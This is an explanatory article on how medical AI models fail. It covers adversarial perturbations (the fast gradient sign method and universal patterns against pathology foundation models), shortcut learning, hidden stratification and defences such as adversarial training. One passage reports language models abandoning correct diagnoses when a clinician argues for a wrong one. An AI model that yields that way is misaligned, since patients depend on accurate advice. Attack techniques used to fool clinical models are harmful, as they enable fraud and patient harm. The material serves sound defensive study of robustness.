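# Brittleness in clinical machine learning: how medical AI models are fooled, the errors that follow, and how risks are caught early

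## What does it mean to call a medical AI model brittle?

Clinical machine learning uses software models that learn from past cases to help with diagnosis, prognosis or medical advice. Some classify images such as scans and photographs. Others use a patient's records to estimate the risk of an event such as death in hospital. Large language models answer medical questions in ordinary prose. A model is brittle when its performance drops sharply after a change in its input or setting that a competent clinician would handle easily. Researchers usually write about the opposite quality, robustness.

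A skin cancer classifier from San Francisco is a typical example of brittleness. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained several neural networks (programs built from many layers of simple numerical units) to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Their representative network, Model A, matched dermatologists on three sets of test photographs. But for 24 of 79 lesions that clinic staff had photographed more than once in the same visit, Model A flagged melanoma in one photograph and not in another. Rotating or flipping a photograph, or altering its brightness or contrast, changed the prediction for 16 of 101 lesions. This surprised the team because the training had already included rotated and brightened copies of the images.

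### From labelled cases to yes-or-no advice

Developers build such a model from cases with a known answer, called a label, such as a biopsy result or whether the patient died. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, used 21,139 intensive care records, each covering 48 hours, to build models that predict death in hospital. They put 70% of the records into a training set. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to the labels. They used another 15% to make choices such as when to stop training. The last 15% formed the test set, which developers hold out until the end to score the finished model.

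Held-out cases usually come from the same source as the training cases, so a good score shows that the model can handle similar cases but is weaker evidence that it can handle rare emergencies. Only 13.2% of the patients in these records died, and a test set of about 3,000 records contains few examples of any one dangerous condition.

The model's raw output is a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into advice. Pias and colleagues tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and chose one that balanced missed deaths against false alarms. In their main tests the threshold was 0.22, so a predicted risk of 0.23 raises an alert and one of 0.21 does not. Young and colleagues set Model A's threshold at 20.9% on one set of photographs because it caught as many melanomas there as the dermatologists did. Since a missed cancer does more harm than an unneeded biopsy, Challen,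 Denny and colleagues argue in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) that developers should build the difference in harm into training.

Thresholds also explain how a slight change in score can reverse the advice. When Young and colleagues transformed their photographs, the median change in Model A's predicted probability was 0.014. A change that small can move a lesion scored 0.20 across the threshold, but it makes no difference to one scored 0.60.

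### The basic measures

Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the condition.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition that the model flags (40 of 50, or 80%). *Specificity* is the share of people without it that the model leaves unflagged (855 of 950, or 90%). *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the condition (40 of 135, or about 30%). It depends on how common the condition is. In a specialist clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 160 correct flags and 80 false ones, raising the positive predictive value to 67%.

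Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and usually lowers specificity. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a chosen threshold because it measures only how well the model ranks patients. It is the chance that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The table contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.90 would mean that the model ranked 42,750 of them correctly. The actual AUROC cannot be calculated from the table alone because it does not contain the patients' scores.

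A model can have a fair AUROC and still give poor advice. *From ABCD to AI*, a 2026 comparison of general-purpose chatbots on melanoma images, reported AUROCs from 0.745 to 0.798 and a specificity of 94.0% for Gemini 3. But the highest sensitivity was 52.0%, from Grok 4, so even that model missed about half the melanomas.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often the predicted event occurs. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 10% risk of a condition, about ten should have it. Young and colleagues calibrated Model A on validation images from their development data, but it was still overconfident on every test set. On the photographs from the veterans' remote dermatology service, 77.2% of its answers were right, compared with the 90.7% the team expected from its accuracy on the validation images.

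All these figures summarise performance on a fixed set of cases. To find brittleness, a tester has to change a case and run the model again.

### Two directions of brittleness

Write *x* for a case, *x′* for an altered version of it, and *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x′*) for the model's answers to the two.

- The model is **over-sensitive** if *x* and *x′* are clinically equivalent but *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x′*).
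- The model is **under-sensitive** if *x* and *x′* differ in facts that should change the answer but *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x′*).

(Neither term refers to sensitivity as used in the table.) The melanoma classifier was over-sensitive because its output changed when someone turned the photograph, even though the lesion was the same.

A brittle model can also be under-sensitive, meaning that its answer stays the same when a change in the question should alter it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) includes an exam question about the first dose of heparin, a blood thinner, for a man who weighs 50 kg. The dose is 60 mL/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/mL = 1,500 units. Doubling his weight to 100 kg doubles the dose to 3,000 units. MedGemma 27B, a medical language model from Google, answered both versions correctly. An under-sensitive model would still have answered 1,500 units, half the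 dose the heavier man needed.

The intensive care models of Pias and colleagues failed in this way. The team took records of surviving patients with healthy readings, pushed one vital sign into a dangerous range for the whole 48 hours, and left the rest alone. One neural network, a "channel-wise" model that processes each measurement separately before combining them, put the risk of death at only 0.01 to 0.08 for body temperatures below 34 °C, far under its alert threshold of 0.22. Abnormally slow breathing did not change its estimate at all. Across all the tests that changed a single vital sign, this network detected 22.4% of the dangerous cases, a simpler neural network 37.8%, and a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, 37.7%. Real patients rarely have one catastrophic reading and otherwise perfect health, and some such patients would survive, although the team labelled them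 all as deaths. The percentages are therefore better evidence that the models had not learned the danger of certain abnormal vital signs than a guide to how many real deaths they would miss.

A model can also change its answer in the wrong direction when a patient's data changes. *DeVisE* (2025) altered vital signs in patient records and measured how language models' predictions changed. General-purpose models reacted strongly, but not consistently in the right direction. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B reacted less, but its predictions changed in the right direction more reliably.

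Common definitions of robustness leave out under-sensitivity, a model's failure to change its answer when it should. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, defines robustness as keeping diagnostic performance when the input varies but the underlying pathology does not. A test that checked only whether answers stay the same would give a perfect score to a program that labelled every photograph "benign". *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) found eight meanings of robustness in 274 publications, including robustness to noisy inputs, missing data, wrong training labels and deliberate attack. A claim that a model is robust therefore means little unless the developer specifies which changes it withstands.

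Reducing a model's resistance to good advice can make it more likely to accept bad advice, and vice versa. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested how language models respond when a clinician argues for a different diagnosis. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, switched to the correct diagnosis in 100.0% of the runs where it was initially wrong, but it also switched to a plausible wrong diagnosis in 97.0% of the runs where it was initially right. Among the 21 models tested, those that accepted good corrections more readily were often less able to resist bad ones.

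### Who decides that two cases are equivalent?

Both definitions depend on a clinical judgement about whether a change to the input should change the model's answer. Anyone can tell that rotating a photograph should not. Changes to text are harder to judge, because a patient's sex matters to the diagnosis of abdominal pain and an anxious tone may itself be a symptom.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how physicians and five language models responded to rewritten patient cases. They excluded cases where a word search flagged gender as relevant, then rewrote the rest by swapping or removing the patient's gender, or by making the language more colourful or more hesitant. The physicians and models decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. Three physicians read each version that went to the panel,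 and none saw two versions of the same case. Because a rewrite could accidentally change the medical content, the team repeated the analysis on only those cases where the physicians' majority answer had stayed the same. In these cases, the physicians' average accuracy changed by 0.8 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Each model answered every version three times and its majority answer counted, so chance variation between runs is a less likely explanation.

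A reasonable working standard is that a model is over-sensitive if it changes its advice when most physicians do not. But as Gourabathina and colleagues point out, an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation does not prove that two texts are clinically equivalent. A physician might send both patients to the clinic but worry more about one.

Other tests rely on weaker judgements. Pias and colleagues had two doctors review 18 of their intensive care cases and used published ranges for vital signs to label the other 177,489. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues used no clinicians. They relied on another language model, GPT-4o mini, for most judgements about which changes to a case were plausible.

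### Inaccuracy, bias and fabrication

A model that gets the original case wrong is inaccurate, regardless of how it answers the altered one. Consistency can make the error harder to notice. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) uses the term "reliable incorrectness" for wrong answers that stay the same however the user words the question. A doctor might mistake this consistency for a sign of confidence.

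A more accurate model can also be less stable. In the tests by Gourabathina and colleagues, GPT-4o had the best accuracy on the original cases, at 91.7% compared with 90.5% for the physicians, but its accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points when the patient's language became more colourful. MedGemma-27B had the lowest accuracy of the five models, but it never lost more than 3.6 points. Anyone choosing between the two by their accuracy on the original cases alone would pick the less stable model. These are net changes, however, so a model would look more stable than it is if its new errors and lucky corrections cancelled out.

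A model is biased against a group if it serves those patients systematically worse than others. Such bias overlaps with brittleness when the altered detail is race or sex. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues put a short phrase giving race, sex and age in front of 150 medical exam questions, and six language models changed their answers in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. MedGemma 27B changed least often, in 16.0%. This is evidence of over-sensitivity, but it is flawed because the phrase gave the patient's age as 45 whenever the question's opening didn't state one, even if the question was about a newborn. The count of changed answers also doesn't show bias, because it doesn't measure whether the changes left one group worse off than another.

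A model can also be brittle without detectable group bias. In a structured test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, the odds of less urgent advice rose 11.7-fold when the description played down the patient's symptoms. Race and gender had no significant effect, according to epocrates' summary, *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). But a model that misses a disease in women at the same high rate in every hospital, however staff word the record, is biased without being brittle.

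Fabrication is the invention of facts, such as a laboratory result that nobody reported. A model can fabricate without any change to its input, so this too is a separate fault from brittleness. The two overlap when information is missing. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removed the second half of a user's last message to see whether the model would point out the gap or ask a question. Some responses assumed what the missing part contained and gave a definite answer. Such an answer is under-sensitive because the model remains just as confident with less evidence, and the assumption behind it is a small fabrication. Anthropic's Opus did not fail in this way in a run of 50 items. A confident answer can still be sensible, for example when it gives conditional advice and warns the user when to seek help.

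### History of the term

People called medical AI brittle before it relied on neural networks. The leading medical programs of the 1970s and 1980s were expert systems, which applied hand-written rules. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) called them "brittle", meaning that they were "difficult to extend beyond the scope originally contemplated by their designers" and usually did not detect their own limitations.

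The main example used by John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on blood infections and meningitis. Within its intended use, it scored as well as specialists in bacterial disease. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of the untreated diarrhoea first. When a user typed in a bacterium that MYCIN had no entry for, it displayed "unrecognized response". That failure is much safer because the physician can see it. McCarthy did not think the cholera error made the program useless. In the discussion printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the lecture, he said that the physician is supposed to supply the common sense.

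Neural networks learn from examples, so nobody has to foresee every rule, but they turned out to have a similar weakness. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google showed that slightly altering a picture of a lion could make a network label it a library. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed that networks could also label images with near certainty when the images contained no recognisable object. A program started with random images, made random changes and kept the versions that raised the network's confidence in any category. LeNet, a network for reading handwritten digits, was soon 99.99% confident in images that looked to people like static. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs, was harder to fool with static but was similarly confident about many regular patterns that people could not recognise. Adding the fooling images to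 LeNet's training data did not solve the problem, because the program could find new ones.

The medical equivalent is a disease missing from the training set. Young and colleagues showed Model A two kinds of skin growth that were not in its training data, actinic and seborrhoeic keratoses, and it was about as confident that they were melanoma as it was for real melanomas. McCarthy's second complaint therefore also applies to a program with no hand-written rules. By 2019, researchers were using the old word "brittle" for deep learning too. In *Nature*'s feature *Why Deep-Learning AIs Are so Easy to Fool* (2019), Douglas Heaven reported researcher Dan Hendrycks's view that deep networks are "fundamentally brittle", and François Chollet of Google said that there were no fixes.

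### Three routes to failure

These failures can arise in three ways. An attacker or tester can create an adversarial example by calculating a small change to an input that makes the model get it wrong. A model can also rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, and make errors when the cue appears without the disease or the disease without the cue. The third is distribution shift, in which a new camera, hospital or group of patients produces data unlike the data the model was trained on. These problems often occur together, since a shortcut that works in one hospital may cause no visible errors until another hospital installs the model.

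## How can a change too small to see reverse a model's answer?

A computer stores a greyscale X-ray as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Many digital images use 256 brightness levels, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a one-level change in a pixel is too small to see. But a neural network combines all these numbers, so thousands of invisible changes can alter its answer if they all push it in the same direction. To make an adversarial example, someone has to work out whether to brighten or darken each pixel.

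The year after Szegedy's team made a network mistake a lion for a library, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple formula for this, the fast gradient sign method:

*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

- *x* is the original image and *x′* is the altered one.
- *y* is the correct label, and θ stands for the model's internal numbers, which stay fixed.
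- *J* is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. Training lowers the loss by adjusting θ, whereas an attack raises it by adjusting *x*.
- ∇ₓ *J* is the gradient. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.
- "sign" keeps only the direction: +1 if brightening the pixel raises the loss and −1 if darkening it does.
- ε (epsilon) is the size of the step. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, then ε = 0.01 moves every pixel by 1% of the full range.

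Goodfellow and his co-authors used the formula to change the label that GoogLeNet, a Google network from 2014, gave to a photograph. They changed each pixel's value by about the smallest step the image format could record.

Computing the gradient requires access to the model's internal numbers, so this is a "white-box" attack. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker lacks that access but may calculate the change on a different model, since the same altered image often fools both. Stronger attacks repeat the calculation in many small steps while keeping the total change within a fixed limit.

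### A worked example

Suppose a linear model detects a disease from an image of 10,000 pixels. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get a score. One patient's score is +0.4. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns that into a probability of about 0.60, so the model reports disease.

To reverse the answer, an attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 1.0, from +0.4 to −0.6. The probability of disease drops to about 0.35, and the model reports no disease.

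Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets brighter or darker by 0.01. Most of the effects on the score cancel out. The standard deviation of their total is 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, so the score typically stays between 0.39 and 0.41. Random noise would typically have to change each pixel by 40% of the brightness range to move the score by 0.4, which anyone could see, while the calculated change needs only a little over 0.4%.

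The random change has to be 100 times larger because 100 is the square root of the number of pixels. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derived this square-root relation for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, and experiments on deep image classifiers agreed with the predictions. An earlier paper, *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), extended the theory to nonlinear classifiers.

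This arithmetic shows how tiny changes can add up, but researchers dispute whether it fully explains why deep networks are vulnerable. Goodfellow's team argued that these networks behave almost linearly around any one image, because developers choose components that are easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found evidence against it. An image and its adversarial version lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network's response was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

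### The first medical demonstrations, and who would gain

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues tested whether medical models had the same weakness. They built three classifiers, one each for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. For each, they took ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further on public medical images. Both white-box and black-box attacks succeeded against all three classifiers.

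*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a policy article by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, brought the results to a wider audience when *Science* published it in March 2019. In its main example, the skin classifier classified a mole as benign with more than 99% confidence. After the team added a faint calculated pattern to the image, it classified the same mole as malignant with 100% confidence. The team stressed that such a pattern has almost no chance of arising by accident.

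The article's main concern was fraud. If an insurer ran a photograph through a melanoma classifier before paying to remove a mole, a dishonest clinic could alter photographs of harmless moles. A company testing a drug could doctor the scans taken after treatment. Some motives would be kinder: a doctor might word a patient's record so that an insurer's software approved a painkiller the patient badly needed. (Later tests of language models examine rewording in more detail.)

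A clinic that wanted to cheat an insurer could use easier methods, such as sending in a photograph of someone else's melanoma or billing for a more expensive procedure than it performed. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged that inflated billing was "rampant" and that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. But they argued that insurers would block the easier methods first. Retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could detect an image from the wrong patient. This check would not catch an adversarial example, because the image still shows the right patient. The forecast is reasonable, but it depends on insurers adopting both the classifiers and the identity checks.

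The article also proposed a defence that does not require a better classifier. When a machine captures an image, the hospital can store a hash, a short code computed from the file. If anyone alters the file later, its hash will no longer match the stored one. Hashing would not reveal that a doctor had held the camera at a misleading angle, because that happens before the image is captured.

### Attacks on medical foundation models

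A foundation model is a large network that turns an input into a list of numerical features, which smaller programs then use for particular tasks. If many hospitals build tools on the same few foundation models, those tools share any weaknesses in the models. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single noise pattern could disrupt seven of these models.

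The team calculated the pattern using only one of the models, UNI2-h, and 900 small images of bowel tissue. They designed it to make the features of each altered image as different as possible from the original features, without changing any pixel value by more than 20 steps out of 255. They then added the same pattern to test images from 50 other patients and used each model to sort the images into nine tissue types. UNI2-h's accuracy fell to 12.27%, about what random guessing would give. Accuracy also fell for models not used in the calculation, from 96.42% to 48.69% for Prov-GigaPath and from 97.23% to 25.52% for Virchow2. Wang and colleagues suggest that the seven models have learned similar features, so a pattern that disrupts one disrupts the others.

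Patterns made for individual images were stronger, reducing accuracy on those images from 97.37% to zero, but they left it at 95.00% when applied to new images.

These results are strong evidence of a shared weakness, but the models only had to label small patches of tissue, which is much simpler than diagnosing a patient from a whole slide. The team warned that commercial products might be vulnerable, but tested none. An attacker would need a way to alter the hospital's images.

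Some newer attacks redraw the image instead of adding noise. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make slightly different versions of chest X-rays. For EfficientNet, one of three classifiers they tested on multiple diseases, AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in a test with one disease, but for only 73.8% in the test with many. In the rest of the multi-disease images, the generator may have changed the visible signs of disease, so a different answer from the classifier was not necessarily a mistake.

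### Random noise compared with calculated change

Three of these teams also tested random noise, which shows how much of the damage comes from the calculation. Wang and colleagues added random noise with the same 20-step limit. Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020), in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, compared one calculated pattern with random patterns of the same overall size on two versions of COVID-Net, an open-source chest X-ray model. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, tested nine models, using three network designs each for chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina.

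| Source | Calculated change | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Hirano and colleagues | 2% of average image size: fooled the models on 86–87% of test images | Same size: 13–22% |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 20 steps of 255: accuracy fell to 12–49% in the three models described above | Same limit: negligible effect |
| Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska | Up to 1% per pixel: repeated-step attacks reversed 93–100% of answers | About 3% per pixel: answer almost always unchanged |

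In the third study, random noise even undid the attacks. A calculated pattern works only if its many small parts act together, and noise disrupts them while leaving the anatomy largely intact. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska used this effect to build an alarm that adds noise to an incoming image, runs the model again and flags the image if the prediction changes sharply. On average, the alarm caught 94.8% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean images. However, the four attacks tested were standard ones not designed to survive added noise, so an attacker who knew about the alarm might do better.

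Random noise can also make a model fail. The COVID-Net models failed on at most 3.9% of images with noise at the 1% level, but on up to 22% at the 2% level. The calculated pattern was about four to six times as damaging, but a hospital still could not accept a 22% failure rate.

### Are deployed models already failing?

For *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (May 2026), Gabriel and Yusuf trained DenseNet121, a common network design, to sort chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. Its accuracy on 150 test images was 89.3%. When they used the fast gradient method to change each pixel by up to 2.1% (ε = 0.021), accuracy fell to 62.0%. They argued that differences in scanner calibration, image compression and network transmission cause changes of a similar size, so clinical systems "may already be operating in their adversarial danger zone".

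The attack result is believable, but the conclusion about scanners does not follow from it. ε limits the size of each pixel's change but not its direction. In the worked example, changing each pixel by 0.021 in the direction chosen to lower the score would lower it by 2.1, while random noise of the same size would typically move it by 0.021. Gabriel and Yusuf did not measure scanner differences or compare the attack with random noise. To support their claim about ordinary artefacts, they cited a survey of medical imaging attacks and a paper about detecting intruders on computer networks.

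They tried blurring the attacked images as a defence, but accuracy fell further, to 34.7%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Ordinary blur may reduce the model's accuracy even without an attack, but they reported no result for blurred images that had not been attacked, so the effect of blur alone is unknown.

The random-noise experiments do not show whether a change of scanner could reverse a model's answer either, because scanner differences are not random. A new machine might make a whole image brighter, or make one side darker than the other. If most of a linear model's weights were positive, brightening every pixel would raise the score, because the effects would mostly add up instead of cancelling out. Researchers can find out by applying realistic changes to images and checking whether the model's answer changes.

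*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 40 kinds of simulated image degradation. Twelve were general, such as noise, blur and JPEG compression. The other 28 imitated faults specific to one type of imaging, such as metal streaks in CT scans, uneven brightness in MRI and stain variations on pathology slides. The team applied them at up to five levels of severity, defined by structural similarity to the original image, where 1 means identical. The mildest level scored 0.90 to 0.98 and the most severe 0.50 to 0.59.

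Some models coped much better than others:

- **Answering questions about images.** Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, had the best accuracy on clean images at 67.0%, but lost 36.1 percentage points on degraded ones. GPT-4o mini started at 50.0% and lost about 6 points. MedGemma, a medical model, lost 3.1.
- **Locating a structure.** After extra training for this task, MedGemma's accuracy was 65.4% on clean images and 22.3% on degraded ones. Compression and random noise did the most damage.
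- **Outlining a structure.** Two specialist models, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, lost little on average. The loss was nearly twice as large when developers had adapted them with LoRA, a cheap method that trains only a small set of added parameters, as when they had retrained the whole model.

Ordinary image degradation can therefore cause serious failures without an attacker. But these faults were simulated, many were easy to see, and Cui and colleagues did not test how well clinicians read the same images. If a radiologist also struggled at the most severe level, which is possible, the model's failure there would not count as brittleness. Real repeat images provide more direct evidence, such as the San Francisco melanoma classifier's conflicting answers about the same mole. So deployed models may well be failing on ordinary images, but an adversarial attack cannot show how often.

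### What adversarial training buys, and what it costs

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while training it and teach it the correct answers for the attacked images. In the version by Goodfellow and colleagues, half of the loss comes from the clean image and half from its adversarial version:

new loss = 0.5 · *J*(θ, *x*, *y*) + 0.5 · *J*(θ, *x′*, *y*)

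The developers keep recalculating *x′* during training because the model's weak points change as it learns. On handwritten digits, this reduced the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network still got an attacked digit wrong, it was 81.4% confident on average. Training with random noise instead of calculated changes left the error rate at 86.2% or higher. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) similarly found that random noise had little effect on vulnerability with everyday photographs unless there was enough of it to reduce ordinary accuracy significantly.

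*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) reported good results for a network that judges the quality of CT images to help hospitals choose a radiation dose. The network looks for small, faint cylinders in scans of a plastic block and rates how confidently a person would see them. The team used 30,000 images, trained five versions of the network, and tested each on a different fifth of the data.

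Adversarial training reduced the success rate of an attack that searches for the smallest effective change from 52% of the network's ratings to 7%, with no statistically significant loss in the network's ability to find the cylinders. Adding attacked images prepared in advance had not helped, so the team had to generate new ones throughout training. The trained network withstood almost all single-step attacks up to about ε = 0.01, but about 60% still succeeded at ε = 0.1.

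Protection against one size of change may not extend to others. *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) found this problem in chest X-ray classifiers, whose performance dropped rapidly as the changes grew. The results of retraining against universal patterns also differ between studies. Hirano and colleagues made COVID-Net more robust by retraining it repeatedly on new patterns, but retraining largely failed in a pneumonia study described in the 2024 survey *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images*.

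The linear model shows why training against small changes might reduce ordinary accuracy. Training it against changes of size ε has the same effect as subtracting ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights from its margin on every case. In the worked example, that penalty is 0.01 × 100 = 1.0, so training would treat a patient correctly scored at +0.4 as a mistake scored at −0.6. The model can reduce the penalty only by relying less on its many weak cues. That does no harm if the cues are just noise, but the model may miss more patients if they are the faint texture of early disease.

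Defending a model against these changes does not always make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. On the handwritten digits, adversarial training reduced the ordinary error rate from 0.94% to 0.84%. In 2019, however, Finlayson and colleagues warned that the general defences then available materially reduced accuracy. The CT network lost no measurable accuracy, but its task, finding a cylinder in a uniform plastic block, is easier than finding subtle disease in a patient.

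For chest X-rays, the benefit was much smaller. When Pal and colleagues retrained their classifier with 75% adversarial images, its AUROC under their own attack rose from 0.44 to 0.54, still far below the 0.80 it had reached on clean images before retraining. Blurring and JPEG compression raised the AUROC only to about 0.46. The team reported the retrained classifier's scores only on attacked images, so it is unknown whether retraining made it worse at reading ordinary X-rays.

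## Why do models learn the wrong cue?

A model can lower its training error by using any cue that predicts the label, even a piece of equipment or the patient's sex. Models therefore learn shortcuts without any attacker, and often without the developer noticing.

In a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. On an X-ray, the sign can be a faint line at the edge of the lung. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is much easier to see. Suppose a training set has 1,000 X-rays with a collapsed lung, 800 of which show a drain, and 1,000 without a collapsed lung, 50 of which show a drain. A model that looks only for drains gets 1,750 of the 2,000 images right (800 + 950), or 87.5%.

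Once a model has found such a cue, training pushes it less to learn anything else. A common loss for one image is −log(*p*), using the natural logarithm, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct label. The loss is 0.69 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.01 at *p* = 0.99. A model that confidently predicts a collapsed lung when it detects a drain therefore has almost no loss left on the 800 treated patients, and training on their images does little more to help it recognise a collapsed lung by its appearance. Images of the 200 untreated patients still help, but they make up only a tenth of the training set.

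A test set from the same source does not expose the problem because drains are just as common in it. The drain-only rule would score about 87.5% there too. A test set from another hospital might not expose it either, since doctors elsewhere use drains for the same reason.

### The chest-drain case

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes this pattern in a DenseNet-121 network trained on ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network's AUROC for collapsed lung was 0.87, which matched the published result for a well-known model of the same kind. But a radiologist who reviewed its mistakes found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain.

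The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains. Of the X-rays with a collapsed lung, 80% showed a drain. The model had an AUROC of 0.94 and a positive predictive value of 0.90 for collapsed lungs with drains, compared with 0.77 and 0.60 for those without. It therefore did better on patients whose doctors had already found and treated the problem. A detection tool is supposed to find the untreated patients, who can die from a collapsed lung.

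A model's overall detection rate can hide poor performance on some patients. Suppose 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, and a model finds 95% of those with drains but only 50% of the rest.

| | Patients | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain (already treated) | 800 | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| No drain | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 860 | 140 | 86% |

A hospital might consider a sensitivity of 86% good enough to buy the model, but the model misses half of the patients who are still undiagnosed.

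Drains may not explain all of the measured gap in AUROC. Untreated collapses may be smaller and harder for anyone to see, and their labels may be less accurate. A more direct test would be to erase the drain from an image and check whether the model's score for that image falls. Whatever the cause, the model was much worse at finding collapsed lungs in untreated patients than its overall AUROC suggested.

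### Failure in a group that nobody labelled

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the wider problem *hidden stratification*, in which one label covers several kinds of case and the model does badly on a kind that nobody has labelled separately. Shortcuts are one cause, and rare or subtle forms of a disease can be another. A hip-fracture model from the Royal Adelaide Hospital had an AUROC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, although the test included just 38 of these.

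The team tried three ways of finding such groups. A clinician can list the important kinds of case and label them in the test set, but this misses any kind not on the list. Reading through the model's errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, takes less work but depends on someone noticing the pattern. Software can also sort images into clusters using the model's internal features, then compare the clusters' error rates. For collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 84% of the images in a low-error cluster and 17% of those in a high-error cluster, which would have given a reviewer a strong hint. On a set of bone X-rays, the same method did not separate the groups the team already knew about.

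Clustering may also fail because a network's internal features may lack the information needed to group its failures. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to discard irrelevant variation between images. Comparing results by age, sex or other recorded details does not help either if the cause is an image property that nobody recorded.

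### Scanners, hospitals and ink

Several studies from 2018 to 2020 found that models were using traces of how hospitals work. For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. One model identified the scanner almost perfectly from the image alone (AUROC 1.00). A second model predicted whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority (0.79) about as well as a third predicted a fracture (0.78).

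The team tested the fracture model on 207 X-rays with fractures and a similar number without, to see what it relied on. They chose the fracture-free X-rays in four ways, each making the two groups of patients more alike than the last.

| How the team chose the fracture-free X-rays | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched for age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched for body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
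| Also matched for scanner, department, order priority and other hospital data | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model did no better than guessing. It had apparently learned to identify patients who were likely to have a fracture rather than to recognize the fracture itself. Matching for age and sex alone, a common check, would not have revealed this.

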